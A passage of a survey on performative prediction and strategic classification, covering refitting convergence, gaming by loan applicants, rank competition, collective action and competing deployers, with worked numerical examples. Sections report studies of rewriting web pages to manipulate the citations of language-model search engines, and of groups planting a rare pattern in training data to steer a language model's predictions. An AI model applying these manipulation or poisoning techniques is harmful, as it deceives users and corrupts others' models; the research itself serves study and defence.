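The theorem requires a loss that curves upwards in the model's parameters, which neural networks don't have. Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, avoided this problem by assuming that subjects respond to a model's predictions and not to its parameters. Squared error curves upwards in the prediction, whatever network produced it. Their approach also needed a stricter limit on how the data can change. They proved that refitting then brings a sufficiently flexible network close to a stable one, as long as the response is weak enough.

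Mofakhami and colleagues tested this with a small network on the same credit data. Their simulated lender rejected each applicant with a probability equal to her predicted risk plus a constant $\delta$, and a rejected applicant came back with the manipulable inputs of another borrower picked at random. Refitting settled when $\delta$ was 0.7 or 0.9, as the theory predicts. But the guarantee for networks holds only when $\delta$ is above about 0.67, so even the safest applicant is rejected about two times in three, and the network's predictions can affect only the remaining third of the rejection probability. The applicants also redraw their inputs at random instead of choosing ones that would lower their predicted risk. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest that the stable network learns to rely less on the manipulable inputs because the random redraws turn them into noise. Subjects who choose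 their changes deliberately might be harder to learn from.

### Settling on a bad model

Even if refitting converges, the resulting model may be poor. Perdomo and colleagues proved that stable and optimal parameters are never further apart than $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$, where $L_z$ limits how fast the loss can change with the data. This bound keeps them close if $L_z$ and $\varepsilon$ are small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, pointed out that $L_z$ is often so large that the bound allows any distance.

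Retraining can go wrong for the lender from the last section. Each of its 200 applicants will fake up to 50 points and will repay only if their true score is at least 600. Suppose the lender starts with a cut-off of 600 and changes it after each round if another cut-off would have made fewer mistakes on the scores it has just recorded. In the first round, 50 applicants who will default fake a score of exactly 600, and one applicant has a true score of 600. A cut-off of 601 would have rejected all 50 defaulters and only one applicant who would repay, so the lender adopts it, and the applicants adjust their faking to the new cut-off.

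| Cut-off | Mistakes expected from the last round's scores | Mistakes after applicants respond |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0 | 50 |
| 601 | 1 | 49 |
| 602 | 2 | 48 |
| 610 | 10 | 40 |
| 625 | 25 | 25 |

The lender stops after 25 refits, at a cut-off of 625. The applicants with a recorded score of exactly 625 are 25 future defaulters and 26 people who will repay, so excluding them would replace 25 mistakes with 26. The cut-off is stable, and it makes 25 mistakes in every later round. A cut-off of 650 would also be stable and would make no mistakes, but refitting never reaches it.

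Miller and colleagues give an example in which retraining settles immediately on a poor prediction. The outcome has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\varepsilon\theta$, where $\theta$ is the prediction, so higher predictions make outcomes more variable. The best fit to any round of data is $\mu$, which is therefore the stable prediction. The optimal prediction is $\mu/(1+\varepsilon^2)$, which is too low on average but reduces the variance by enough to lower the total error. If $\mu = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 2$, the stable prediction of 10 has an expected squared error of 400, while the optimal prediction of 2 has an error of 80.

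They also constructed a problem in which every refit makes the deployer's loss worse. In one version, the data are always at $z = 0.75\,\theta$ and the loss is $-\theta z + \tfrac12\theta^2$, where lower is better. A deployer at $\theta = 8$ faces data at 6 and has a loss of −16. Moving to $\theta = 6$ would improve the loss to −18 if the data stayed at 6, but they shift to 4.5 in response and the loss becomes −9. Repeated refitting moves $\theta$ towards zero, which is the only stable model and the one with the highest performative risk. The convergence theorem applies here because $\varepsilon$ is 0.75, below the limit $\gamma/\beta$ of 1. The loss function is contrived, since it doesn't measure prediction error, but the example proves that convergence alone is not evidence of a good model.

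To look for the optimal model directly, a deployer has to learn how subjects respond. Miller and colleagues propose deploying a series of random models, estimating from the results how the data shift with the parameters, and then calculating the best model from that estimate. In the credit simulation, this gave more accurate models than two retraining methods did, at sensitivities of both 0.0001 and 100. At 0.0001 applicants barely change anything, so the stable and optimal models should be nearly the same. The difference in accuracy there probably reflects how far each method had got in its search, though Miller and colleagues take it as further evidence that stable models are worse than optimal ones. To use their method, a real lender would have to try out random models on real applicants.

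*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows how bad a stable model can be. The paper is about predictions that change outcomes but not inputs, as when a high interest rate causes a default, so it doesn't cover gaming. In that setting a deployer can always find a stable model efficiently, even if outcomes respond to predictions in sudden jumps. Such a model's predictions match average outcomes, overall and within any group from a list fixed in advance. But a model can pass every test of this kind while explaining none of the variation in outcomes and having the highest possible performative risk.

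### Swings, and a thousand rounds of retraining

In Frankel and Kartik's linear model, refitting can swing the weight on an input between extremes. The best-fitting weight for data collected at a weight of $\beta$ (here the weight on the input, not the smoothness) is $1/(1+m^2\beta^2)$, where $m$ measures how easy the input is to manipulate. With $m = 1$ and a first weight of 1, refits give 0.5, 0.8, 0.61 and 0.73, and settle on 0.68. With $m = 3$ they end up alternating between 0.87 and 0.13. At the high weight, people game the input so much that it carries almost no information, so the deployer nearly drops it at the next refit. People then stop gaming, the input looks informative again, and the deployer restores its weight. Leaving aside errors in the constant, the expected squared error alternates between 5.2 and 0.76. A deployer that ignored the data would have an error of 1, and one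 that kept the weight at ⅓ would have an error of 0.56.

Björkegren and colleagues saw the same alternation in a simulation with three inputs when the deployer refitted on the latest round alone. They also let it refit on the data from all past rounds together, which produced these squared errors:

| Rule | If nobody responds | After subjects respond |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.27 | 3,961 |
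| First refit | 3.3 | 626 |
| Second refit | 12.9 | 8.4 |
| Third refit | 9.3 | 4.4 |
| 100th refit | 8.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,000th refit | 9.2 | 1.96 |
| Rule that anticipates the response | 9.2 | 1.94 |

The parameters were chosen to show how standard methods can fail. The outcome depends almost entirely on the first input, which is also the easiest to manipulate, and people with high values of it are ten times as good at gaming as everyone else. Ordinary regression gives this input a weight of about 3. The good gamers respond by raising their scores by about 93 points, in a population whose true outcomes mostly lie within 7 points of zero. The first refit reduces the weight to 0.06 but puts a weight of 2.1 on the second input, so people manipulate that one instead. For two rounds, the model's error is far larger than the error of about 10 that a deployer would get by predicting the average outcome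 for everyone.

Most of the improvement happens by the third refit. Progress is then very slow, because each new round is a smaller share of the accumulated data, and the data from the disastrous early rounds is never removed. A lender that refitted every month would need 83 years for 1,000 rounds. It can avoid the worst of this by starting with a rule that anticipates gaming, even a crude one. When Björkegren and colleagues gave the deployer estimates of manipulation costs that were double the true values and ignored all interactions between inputs, its first rule had an error of 10.8, and two refits reduced that to 2.5.

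In this simulation, strategic drift does severe damage in a single round, and retraining at first replaces one bad rule with another. But the simulated subjects are programmed to respond fully and immediately, and the case was deliberately chosen to be a bad one.

### Who adapts faster

All these models let subjects finish responding before the deployer refits. Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021), in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?*, argue that the order of moves depends on how often each side updates. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers do best to write messages that get past it, and the deployer is the leader, as in the standard theory. If the deployer retrains the filter every few hours and spammers change their messages once a week, beating today's filter is pointless. The spammers become the leaders, because they have to choose the messages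 that will do best against the retrained filter.

Zrnic and colleagues mention ride-hailing drivers who did something similar. The drivers occasionally logged off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the apparent shortage, and then logged back on.

Both the deployer and the subjects can be better off when the subjects lead. In a one-input version of an example by Zrnic and colleagues, the input would predict the outcome perfectly if nobody inflated it, and subjects can inflate it by up to 2 units. If the deployer leads, it knows they will inflate by the full 2, and its best weight is 0.2. Each subject then gains 0.4, and the expected squared error is 0.8, compared with 1 if the deployer ignored the input. If the subjects lead, they know that the more they inflate, the less weight the deployer will give the input. Inflating by 2 would still gain them 0.4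 each, but inflating by 1 makes the deployer choose a weight of 0.5, which gains them 0.5 each and reduces the expected squared error to 0.5.

That example depends on a formula with no constant term. With a constant, the deployer could subtract the inflation, since it is the same for everyone. Zrnic and colleagues have a more robust result for logistic regression when only subjects with an unfavourable label manipulate, as with spam. In that setting, neither side ever does worse if the subjects lead than if the deployer leads. In their simulations, both sides did strictly better with subjects leading when subjects could change their inputs a lot and most cases were unfavourable. The order made no difference when manipulation was limited.

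To lead effectively, a slow deployer must also experiment. In the theorem of Zrnic and colleagues, the slow deployer tries slightly different models, waits for the full response to each, and moves towards those that perform best. A deployer that only refits at long intervals is doing repeated risk minimisation and may end up at a bad stable model. Some deployers also cannot choose to be fast. An email provider hears about missed spam within hours, but a lender may wait a year or more to learn whether a loan was good, and applicants can find out much sooner what gets people approved.

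The advantage of letting subjects lead also depends on their acting together. Zrnic and colleagues treat the whole population as taking a single joint action and assume that it learns over time which action benefits it most after the deployer has reacted. That description fits a spammer who sends millions of messages, or drivers who agree to log off together, but not loan applicants who act separately. One applicant's restraint barely affects the refitted model, so each does best to inflate her inputs as far as she profitably can.

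## Competition among subjects for limited places

The lender in the earlier examples approves everyone above its cut-off, so one applicant's faking doesn't affect another's chances. But when a university has only 100 places, an applicant who climbs into the top 100 pushes someone else out. Economists call this effect of one person's choice on another's payoff an *externality*. The best response leaves externalities out, since the subject considers only the classifier and her own costs.

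Detection, like scarcity of places, is a source of externalities. If half a school's applicants claim to be top of their class, the university will probably start checking, and each false claim becomes more likely to be caught. Tricks also spread, because applicants can copy what they see got a classmate admitted. Hossain, Micha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Strategic Classification with Externalities* that even the standard example of parents buying unread books involves an externality, because books would no longer be cheap if all parents did this.

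### Two applicants and one place

Suppose Anna has a true score of 620 and Ben has 600, and they compete for one place that is worth 1 to each. An interview adds some luck. With equal scores each has a 50% chance, and every point of lead adds one percentage point, up to certainty at 50 points. Either of them can pay 0.2 for coaching in test tricks, which adds 30 points to a score and nothing to ability. Their expected payoffs are:

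| | Ben does not pay | Ben pays |
|---|---|---|
| Anna does not pay | Anna 0.7, Ben 0.3 | Anna 0.4, Ben 0.4 |
| Anna pays | Anna 0.8, Ben 0 | Anna 0.5, Ben 0.1 |

Each does better by paying, whatever the other does, so both pay. Anna still leads by 20 points and her chance is still 70%, but each is 0.2 worse off than if neither had paid, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

If two applicants each inflate their test scores by 30 points, the university can still rank them as well as before. Competition can therefore change the inputs a great deal without harming a model used only to pick the best of a pool. But if the university used the scores to predict something absolute, such as whether a student will pass the first year, both scores would be 30 points too high.

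This depends on Anna and Ben facing equal costs. If the coaching cost Anna 0.4, she would not buy it, since it raises her chance by only 0.3. Ben would still buy it and would then rank first. Frankel and Kartik's point about differences in gaming ability applies to rankings too.

### Rewards that depend on rank

*Strategic ranking* (Liu, Garg and Borgs, 2021) studies the same competition in a large population. Each applicant has a skill and chooses an effort, and her score is her skill multiplied by an increasing function of her effort. The school sets a probability of admission for each rank, and the probabilities must add up to the number of places. In equilibrium, no applicant can do better by changing only her own effort.

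They proved that in every equilibrium each applicant has the same chance of admission as if the school had ranked applicants by skill before anyone made an effort. A more skilled applicant needs less effort to reach any given score, so any score that is worth the effort for a less skilled applicant is also worth it for her. In strategic classification, by contrast, the deployer has to move its cut-off to stay accurate.

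The ranking stays the same, but it can be expensive to maintain. Each admitted applicant has to work just hard enough that the best of those below would gain nothing by overtaking her. Liu and colleagues compare this to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays what the runner-up would have bid. Their formulas, with the functions they use for illustration and places for a fifth of applicants, give these results:

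| | Admit the top fifth | Lottery among the top two-fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Effort cost, as a share of the value of all places | 65% | 39% |
| Average score of those admitted | 1.60 | 1.01 |
| Average score of all applicants | 0.32 | 0.40 |

Under the strict rule, the last applicant admitted puts in effort worth as much as the place. The lottery reduces the pressure on applicants and leads some who would otherwise have given up to make some effort, but it gives the school a weaker intake. Liu and colleagues also found that strict admission is not always best even for the school, since a rule with three levels of admission probability can produce higher scores among those admitted.

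This model treats effort as useful, like studying, because the school values high scores in themselves. If the effort were pure gaming, applicants would waste 65% of the value of the places, and the high scores would be worth nothing to the school. The proof that the ranking stays the same would still hold, because it does not depend on what the school values.

Competition ranks applicants by skill only if they have the same opportunities. Liu and colleagues extend the model to two groups, one of which scores higher for the same skill and effort because it has better schools. If the advantage multiplies scores by 1.2, an applicant from the other group with a skill of 100 ranks level with a rival whose skill is about 83. Competition then preserves a ranking that was already wrong, and disadvantaged applicants have to work harder for the same chance of a place.

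### Detection and crowding

Hossain and colleagues give a more general account. The deployer publishes a linear scoring rule $f$, and all subjects then choose their inputs at the same time. Subject $i$ has the payoff

$$u_i = g_i f(x_i') - c(x_i,x_i') - \sum_{j\neq i} t_{ij},$$

where $g_i$ is what a point of score is worth to her and $t_{ij}$ is the harm that subject $j$ causes her, which depends on what both of them do. They look for a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone's inputs are a best response to everyone else's.

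Such games can have several equilibria, and a deployer would not know which to prepare for. Hossain and colleagues proved that there is exactly one if manipulation costs grow with the square of the change, any two subjects harm each other equally, and the total harm to each subject is a smooth, convex function of everyone's manipulation (roughly, it rises ever faster). Under these conditions, there is a single function that rises whenever any subject improves her own payoff. It has only one peak, so subjects who take turns to best respond will converge to it, and the deployer can calculate where they will end up.

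One of their formulas describes the risk of an audit. The harm to a subject grows with the square of her own manipulation times the square of other people's, so audits don't harm honest subjects. Suppose everyone starts at 0 on an input that runs from 0 to 1, and faking brings a subject twice the amount faked, minus the square of that amount. Without audits, everyone fakes the full 1. If the audit harm has a weight of 0.9, everyone fakes about 0.70. The uniqueness proof requires a weight below 1 in this example, and even at that limit people would fake 0.68, so the deterrent is fairly mild.

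Another of their formulas describes crowding, which hurts honest people as well. Some countries favour immigrants who promise to settle in thinly populated areas. If many applicants promise this only to be admitted, and leave soon afterwards, they still push up rents for those who promised sincerely.

Given enough past groups of subjects, with their true inputs and labels, the deployer can learn a linear rule that does nearly as well as the best one once subjects have manipulated their inputs and reached equilibrium, even if the number of subjects varies from year to year. But the deployer has to know both the cost function and the harm function, which few real deployers do. Hossain and colleagues tested the idea only on synthetic data, where a rule trained on honest inputs mostly did badly once subjects manipulated, but less badly when costs and externalities were stronger.

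Cheating can also become safer as more people cheat. Suppose a deployer can investigate only 10 suspicious files a year, and 100 applicants could each gain 1 by faking but would lose 3 if caught. A lone faker is certain to be caught. If all 100 fake, each has a 10% risk and an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. Faking is worthwhile only for applicants who expect more than 40 fakers, so either nobody fakes or everybody does. The three conditions exclude this case because it has two equilibria. The model could stay accurate for years and then fail within one application season.

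### Copying accepted applicants

Few subjects can work out a best response, but many can see who was accepted. Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Independent Manipulation*, model subjects who look for accepted people similar to themselves and change their inputs to resemble them. A subject's changed inputs must be within some distance $\delta$ of those of an accepted person she can see. Her options therefore depend on other people's inputs, and Lv and colleagues proved that no response function based only on her own inputs and the classifier can describe this dependence. They train their classifier on simulated imitation and randomly vary which accepted people each subject can see.

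They derive imitation from a fairness requirement that a deployer treat similar people similarly. But people would have reason to copy under an ordinary cut-off too, and each success gives others a less costly example to follow. In the earlier lending example, the cut-off is 650, faking costs 0.02 a point, and a loan is worth 1. An applicant at 610 does not know the cut-off, and the only accepted person she knows has a score of 690. Copying him would cost 1.60, so she does nothing. Then a neighbour fakes a score of 650 and gets a loan. Copying the neighbour costs 0.80, so she does it.

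Imitation makes strategic drift slower at first than the standard theory predicts, because the trick has to travel from person to person.

### Web pages competing for a language model's attention

Some search engines now use a language model to read the pages they retrieve, write an answer and cite its sources. Owners of web pages want the model to cite their pages early, but only one page can come first. A small industry offers to rewrite pages to improve their position. A rewrite is gaming if it changes the style of a product description but not the product.

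*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested nine ways of rewriting pages, such as adding statistics or quotations or adopting an authoritative tone, and measured how many places a page moved up in the order of citations. The tests used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents, covering product recommendations (retail goods, video games and books) and question answering (web, news and debate). When a single page adopted a method, only 3 of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a statistically significant gain with GPT-4o-mini as the search engine's model, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku.

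The most successful method put a summary written for language models at the top of the page. It raised retail products by 0.36 places on average, though 61% did not move and 13% fell. Moving an unaltered retail page to the front of the material the model reads raised it by 2.77 places. Most of these methods would therefore have done little damage even if no competitor had copied them.

Puerto and colleagues then let more pages adopt the two best methods, from one in ten to all ten. The gain per adopter fell steadily towards zero. That end point was almost inevitable, since pages cannot all move up the same list. The more informative result is that early adopters gained an advantage and then lost it as others caught up, which gives everyone a reason to keep looking for new tricks.

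*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the bank Capital One, found that unchanged pages lose visibility when competitors rewrite theirs. The researchers used five pages per query and let up to four competitors rewrite their pages. They scored visibility by how many words of the answer cite a page and how early those words come. An unchanged page scored 20.0 when no competitor rewrote, and 18.0 on average across all the levels of competition tested. When all four competitors rewrote, a page that used any single standard trick scored below the 20.0 that an unchanged page scored without competition.

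Their own method trains a small language model to read the competing pages and pick a combination of tricks that suits the situation. Its visibility fell by 11.4% between no competition and full competition, less than any other method's. But the simulated competitors used older methods, so the experiment does not show what would happen if they all used this one. A language model also graded the results lower on faithfulness to the original sources, giving them 4.9, compared with 8.3 for answers based on unaltered pages. Sourirajan and colleagues reply that this measure does not distinguish invented material from true additions.

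*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) describes a prisoner's dilemma among brands that want a language model to recommend them. The first brand to optimise its description had a payoff of 0.802 on the study's scale, but when every brand optimised, each had a payoff of 0.007. Fictional brands that did not optimise while others did got no recommendations in 1,414 trials. When every brand optimised, the models mostly went back to recommending the established brand, whose success rate was 99.4% with Claude, 96.2% with GPT and 84.9% with Gemini.

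Repeated rewriting can also make pages worse. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated five rounds between a supplier that rewrites its pages and a search platform that warns its model about manipulation. The pages accumulated unsupported claims, and both the pages and the answers ended up worse than they would have without the rewriting. *CHASE* (2026), a 20-round simulation, found that creators who adapt to a fixed language-model ranker can change the relationship between rank and quality.

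These are all simulations, and most start after the search engine has retrieved the pages. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of 45 studies, reports only moderate confidence that wide adoption erodes individual gains, partly because few studies cover the real web.

### Model developers on a public leaderboard

Companies that build language models are themselves subjects of a public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the votes determine the ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that some developers could test many versions in private and publish only the best. It counted 27 private versions from Meta before the company released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard.

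A developer that tests many versions of a model and picks the best noisy score gets a higher result, even if all the versions are equally good. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 identical models will on average score about 20 points too high. With two versions, the average gain is less than 6 points. Developers that can test more versions therefore have an advantage, and a competitor that submits only one model falls in the ranking even though its model is no worse than before.

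Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with openly available weights had together received less than a third. In their experiments, training on such data improved results on a related test by up to 112%.

LMArena, which runs the site, replied that any developer may test models before release and that it publishes scores only for models that developers release to the public. It objected to simulations that treat all versions as equally good, since a developer that tests several may be finding out which is best. It also noted that the 112% came from a test with a language model as the judge, not from votes on the site. The objection to the simulations has some merit, because a developer that picks the top-scoring version is selecting partly for quality, which is improvement, and partly for luck, which is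 gaming. New votes on the released model should remove some of the luck, but they would not correct for tuning a model to please voters rather than to be useful.

### Subjects who act together

Subjects can also cooperate instead of competing. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023) study what a group can achieve if its members agree to change the data on which a deployer trains its model. In one strategy, members add an unusual pattern to their inputs and attach a label the group has chosen. The model learns to associate the pattern with that label, and later predicts the label for anyone whose input contains the pattern.

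Let $\alpha$ be the group's share of the training data and $\xi$ the share of everyone else's data that contains the pattern by chance. If the deployer's classifier fits the data as well as possible, the group's success rate is at least

$$1 - \Delta\,\xi\,\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly the other data with the pattern point to a different label. Suppose one CV in 2,000 contains the pattern by chance and $\Delta$ is 1. A group that supplies 0.5% of the CVs is then sure to succeed at least 90% of the time. If one CV in 20 contained the pattern, the same guarantee would take a third of all CVs. The group has to outnumber the accidental uses of its pattern, and a rare pattern makes that easy.

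The result assumes that members can influence labels as well as inputs, that the deployer trains on their data, and that it does not notice and remove the pattern. Freelancers who describe their own skills on a job platform have more control over labels than loan applicants, who cannot label themselves as having repaid. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues tested the theory on tens of thousands of CVs from such a platform, in more than 2,000 training runs of a language model, and found that very small groups could steer its predictions.

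*The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov, Fawkes and colleagues, 2024) showed that a group's success depends heavily on the deployer's learning algorithm, for example on whether it gives extra weight to cases that the model gets wrong. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) simulated fans who add an artist's song to their playlists at carefully chosen positions. With less than 0.01% of the training data, the fans could increase recommendations of the song up to 25 times. The recommender's overall performance hardly changed, so a platform that watched only average accuracy would not have noticed the fans' effect.

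## Several models judging the same population

Most people who want a loan can apply to more than one lender, and most malware authors have to get past more than one security product. A deployer's data therefore depend on its competitors' models as well as its own, because people adjust their credit files to suit whichever lenders they hope to borrow from. Subjects can also respond to a model by going elsewhere, without changing any input.

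### Two lenders that both refit

In an earlier example, a lender published an estimate of how many accounts its applicants hold on average, and applicants treated the figure as a target. Now let two lenders, A and B, each publish an estimate, and let applicants respond to both. The true average among A's applicants is

$$10 + 0.5\,\theta_A + b\,\theta_B,$$

where $b$ is the effect of B's estimate on A's applicants. The formula for B is the same with the letters swapped. In every round, each lender replaces its estimate with the average it has just observed. If $b$ were zero, both would settle at 20, as the single lender did. If both start at 0, their estimates develop as follows:

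| Refits | $b = 0.3$ | $b = 0.6$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 3 | 24.4 | 33.1 |
| 10 | 44.6 | 159 |
| 20 | 49.4 | 573 |

With $b = 0.3$ the estimates approach 50, and with $b = 0.6$ they grow without limit. Neither lender could have predicted the growth from its own influence on applicants, which is 0.5 in both cases and would not cause growth by itself. Either lender could stop the growth by no longer refitting. If B froze its estimate at 20, A would settle at 44. But B's applicants would then hold 46.4 accounts on average, so B's estimate would be too low by 26.4.

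In this example, the two kinds of drift are also harder to separate. When B changes its estimate, A's data shift even if A has kept its own model secret and unchanged. This is ordinary drift for A, even though it happens because applicants are responding strategically to B. A study of one firm's records could therefore understate how much accuracy lenders as a group lose to gaming.

### Stable equilibrium and Nash equilibrium

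Narang, Faulkner and colleagues (2022), in *Multiplayer Performative Prediction*, work out the general theory. Each of $n$ deployers has its own parameters $\theta_i$ and its own loss $\ell_i$, and draws its data from a distribution $D_i(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ that depends on everyone's parameters. In a *performatively stable equilibrium*, each model is the best fit to the data that all the models together produce:

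$$\theta_i^* = \arg\min_{\theta_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_i(\theta_1^*,\dots,\theta_n^*)}\,\ell_i(z;\theta_i).$$

In a *Nash equilibrium*, no deployer could lower its loss by changing its model, even after allowing for the effect of the change on its data:

$$\theta_i^* = \arg\min_{\theta_i}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_i(\theta_i,\,\theta_{-i}^*)}\,\ell_i(z;\theta_i),$$

where $\theta_{-i}^*$ stands for the other deployers' models. With only one deployer, these are the stable and the optimal model.

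Simple retraining leads to the stable equilibrium if the deployers' combined sensitivity is low enough. Let $\varepsilon_i$ limit how far deployer $i$'s data move when the whole set of models changes by one unit, and let $\beta_i$ and $\gamma_i$ describe its loss as in the case of a single deployer. Narang and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a unique stable equilibrium from any starting point if

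$$\rho = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n \left(\frac{\varepsilon_i\beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right)^2} < 1.$$

In the example of the two lenders, $\rho$ is 0.82 when $b = 0.3$ and 1.10 when $b = 0.6$. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If each lender's own effect were 0.8 and the other's 0.1, $\rho$ would be 1.14, but the estimates would still converge. The guarantee is harder to obtain with more deployers. If each contributes a ratio of 0.5, three deployers satisfy the condition but four do not. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) takes a separate stability result for algorithms that keep updating a model as data arrive and extends it from one deployer to many.

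Retraining does not generally find a Nash equilibrium, just as it can miss a single deployer's optimal model. Narang and colleagues proved that, under stricter conditions, deployers can find the Nash equilibrium by adding small random changes to their models and observing how the data change. One sufficient set of conditions is $\rho < \tfrac12$ and a further restriction on how the models influence the data. In their example of two websites that forecast elections, this restriction holds if each site's forecasts affect its own data more than the other site's forecasts do.

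The two equilibria coincide for the lenders above, but they can differ when firms set prices. Two ride-hailing firms each choose a price increase $x$ over the usual fare, and each firm's demand is $70 - 0.5x + 0.25x'$, where $x'$ is its rival's increase. A firm's payoff is its demand times $x$, minus a penalty of $x^2/2$ that discourages extreme prices. Firms that retrain treat the latest demand as fixed and end up with an increase of 56 and a payoff of 1,568 each. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm takes into account that raising its price drives customers away, so both choose 40 and get 1,600 each. If they colluded, they would choose about 47 and get 1,633 each.

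Narang and colleagues simulated a market of this kind with data on Uber and Lyft rides from 11 locations in Boston. They assumed, rather than estimated, that a 50% price increase cuts demand by 75%. The Nash equilibrium gave the two firms about 90% of the best joint payoff, and the stable equilibrium gave them about 83%. When both firms understood their own effect on demand but at least one ignored its rival's, both earned less than in the Nash equilibrium. But if one firm ignored every effect of prices on demand, its better-informed rival earned more than in the Nash equilibrium.

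### When learning becomes chaotic

*Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies forecasters who predict the same outcome and change it by acting on their predictions, as hedge funds do when they forecast a price and then trade. The forecasts affect the outcome but not the inputs, so this is not a model of gaming. Each forecaster has an influence $\lambda_i$, which for a hedge fund could be its capital. The more weight forecasters put on an input, the more the outcome moves against it. In each round, forecasters adjust their weights to improve the fit, by an amount that depends on a learning rate $\eta$.

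Whether the weights converge depends on the learning rate relative to the total influence $L = \sum_i \lambda_i$. Piliouras and Yu proved that, under some technical conditions, the weights converge for any given $L$ if the learning rates are low enough. They also proved, for two inputs, that at any given learning rate the weights become chaotic once $L$ is large enough. New forecasters entering the market can therefore make the weights chaotic even if the existing forecasters keep their learning rates low.

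In their simulation, all forecasters start with the same weights on two inputs, and the share $p$ of the weight on the first input follows

$$p_{t+1} = \frac{p_t}{p_t + (1-p_t)\,e^{20\eta(1+L)(p_t - 0.7)}}.$$

The stable share is 0.7. Near it, each round multiplies the share's distance from 0.7 by $1 - 4.2\,\eta(1+L)$, so the share can settle there only if $\eta(1+L)$ is below about 0.48. With $L = 14$ and a first share of 0.2, a learning rate of 0.02 gives next values of 0.83, 0.69 and 0.70. A learning rate of 0.05 gives 1.00, 0.84, 0.39, 0.98, 0.47 and 0.96, and the share never settles. Formally, chaos here means that there are infinitely many starting points from which any two paths keep coming arbitrarily close together and then separating again, so nobody can forecast far ahead without knowing the starting point exactly.

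Only the total influence matters in this simulation, so fourteen funds with an influence of 1 each behave like one fund with an influence of 14. A fund whose model fails every few rounds might blame news or the economy, but the cause is that all the funds update too fast.

### Choosing where to apply

A lender that competes for customers may accept some gaming on purpose. Suppose the 200 applicants with true scores from 500 to 699 can each fake up to 50 points, and two lenders use the same score but set their own cut-offs. Each applicant wants one loan and goes to the lender that requires less faking, or picks at random if both require the same amount. A lender earns 15 if a borrower repays and loses 50 if she defaults.

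A single lender would choose 650 and make no mistakes. If both choose 650, each lends to 50 good borrowers and earns 750. But if B lowers its cut-off to 649, it attracts all 50 of the good applicants who have to fake, half of the 50 who do not have to, and one defaulter, and earns 1,075. Each lender gains by undercutting the other by a point until both reach 640, where each earns 500 and together they lend to 10 people who will default. Both know exactly how applicants respond, so the extra defaults come from competition, not from a failure to anticipate gaming.

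When providers compete, better data can also lead to worse predictions for the public. Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, for people who choose among providers and want accurate predictions.

In a hypothetical example, three firms each recommend one of two phone tariffs to 200 customers. The first tariff is better for 120 of them and the second for 80. Customers choose at random among the firms that recommend the right tariff for them, or among all three if none does. At first the firms cannot tell customers apart. If all three recommended the first tariff to everyone, each would get about 67 customers, but a firm that switched to the second would get the 80 customers it suits. So one firm switches, and every customer can then find a firm that recommends the right tariff.

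Then a new input lets the firms divide customers into a group of 150, of whom 105 need the first tariff, and a group of 50, of whom 15 do. A single firm would now make 60 mistakes instead of 80. With three firms, a firm that recommends the majority's tariff, as the other two do, gets a third of the group. If it recommended the other tariff, it would get only the 30% who need that one. All three firms therefore give the same advice within each group, and 60 customers get the wrong tariff, whereas none did before. Loan applicants who are likely to default do not want accurate predictions, so the result does not carry over directly to lending.

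### One shared score or several separate ones

Lenders can also buy the same score from an outside company, as many German lenders do with the SCHUFA score. Every point an applicant fakes then counts with every lender. In the example of the 200 applicants, someone who wants a loan worth 1 from each of two lenders would fake up to 100 points instead of 50, and the lenders would need a cut-off of 700 to keep defaulters out. A new trick also damages every lender's data at once.

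When lenders use separate scores, a trick that works at one may fail at another, but applicants can shop around for a favourable mistake. Suppose each score wrongly approves 10% of people who will default and wrongly refuses 10% of people who will repay. If five lenders share one score, a defaulter has a 10% chance of getting a loan somewhere, and a good borrower has a 10% chance of being unable to borrow anywhere. If each lender has its own score and the mistakes are independent, the defaulter's chance rises to 41%, and the good borrower's risk falls to one in 100,000. Real scores share much of their information, so their mistakes overlap and the true figures would lie in between. A lender with its own score also has to allow for some of its applicants having already been refused elsewhere.

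Separate models are a greater obstacle for a malware author who wants to reach every security firm's customers than for a loan applicant. The applicant needs only one approval, but the malware author has to get his file past every detector. If he is content to reach only the customers of the firm with the weakest detector, he is in the same position as the applicant.

### Lenders and applicants who copy what works

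The models so far assume that deployers or subjects calculate. Couto, Barsotti and Santos (2025), in *Collective dynamics of strategic classification*, assume instead that both mostly copy whoever is doing better. Their follow-up, *Population size effects on strategic classification dynamics* (2026), adds limited numbers of lenders and applicants. Lenders copy other lenders, applicants who would repay copy one another, and so do applicants who would default. In the follow-up, someone with a payoff of $f$ who looks at another of the same kind with a payoff of $f'$ adopts the other's strategy with probability

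$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-s(f'-f)}},$$

where $s$ is the strength of imitation. Now and then someone tries a strategy at random.

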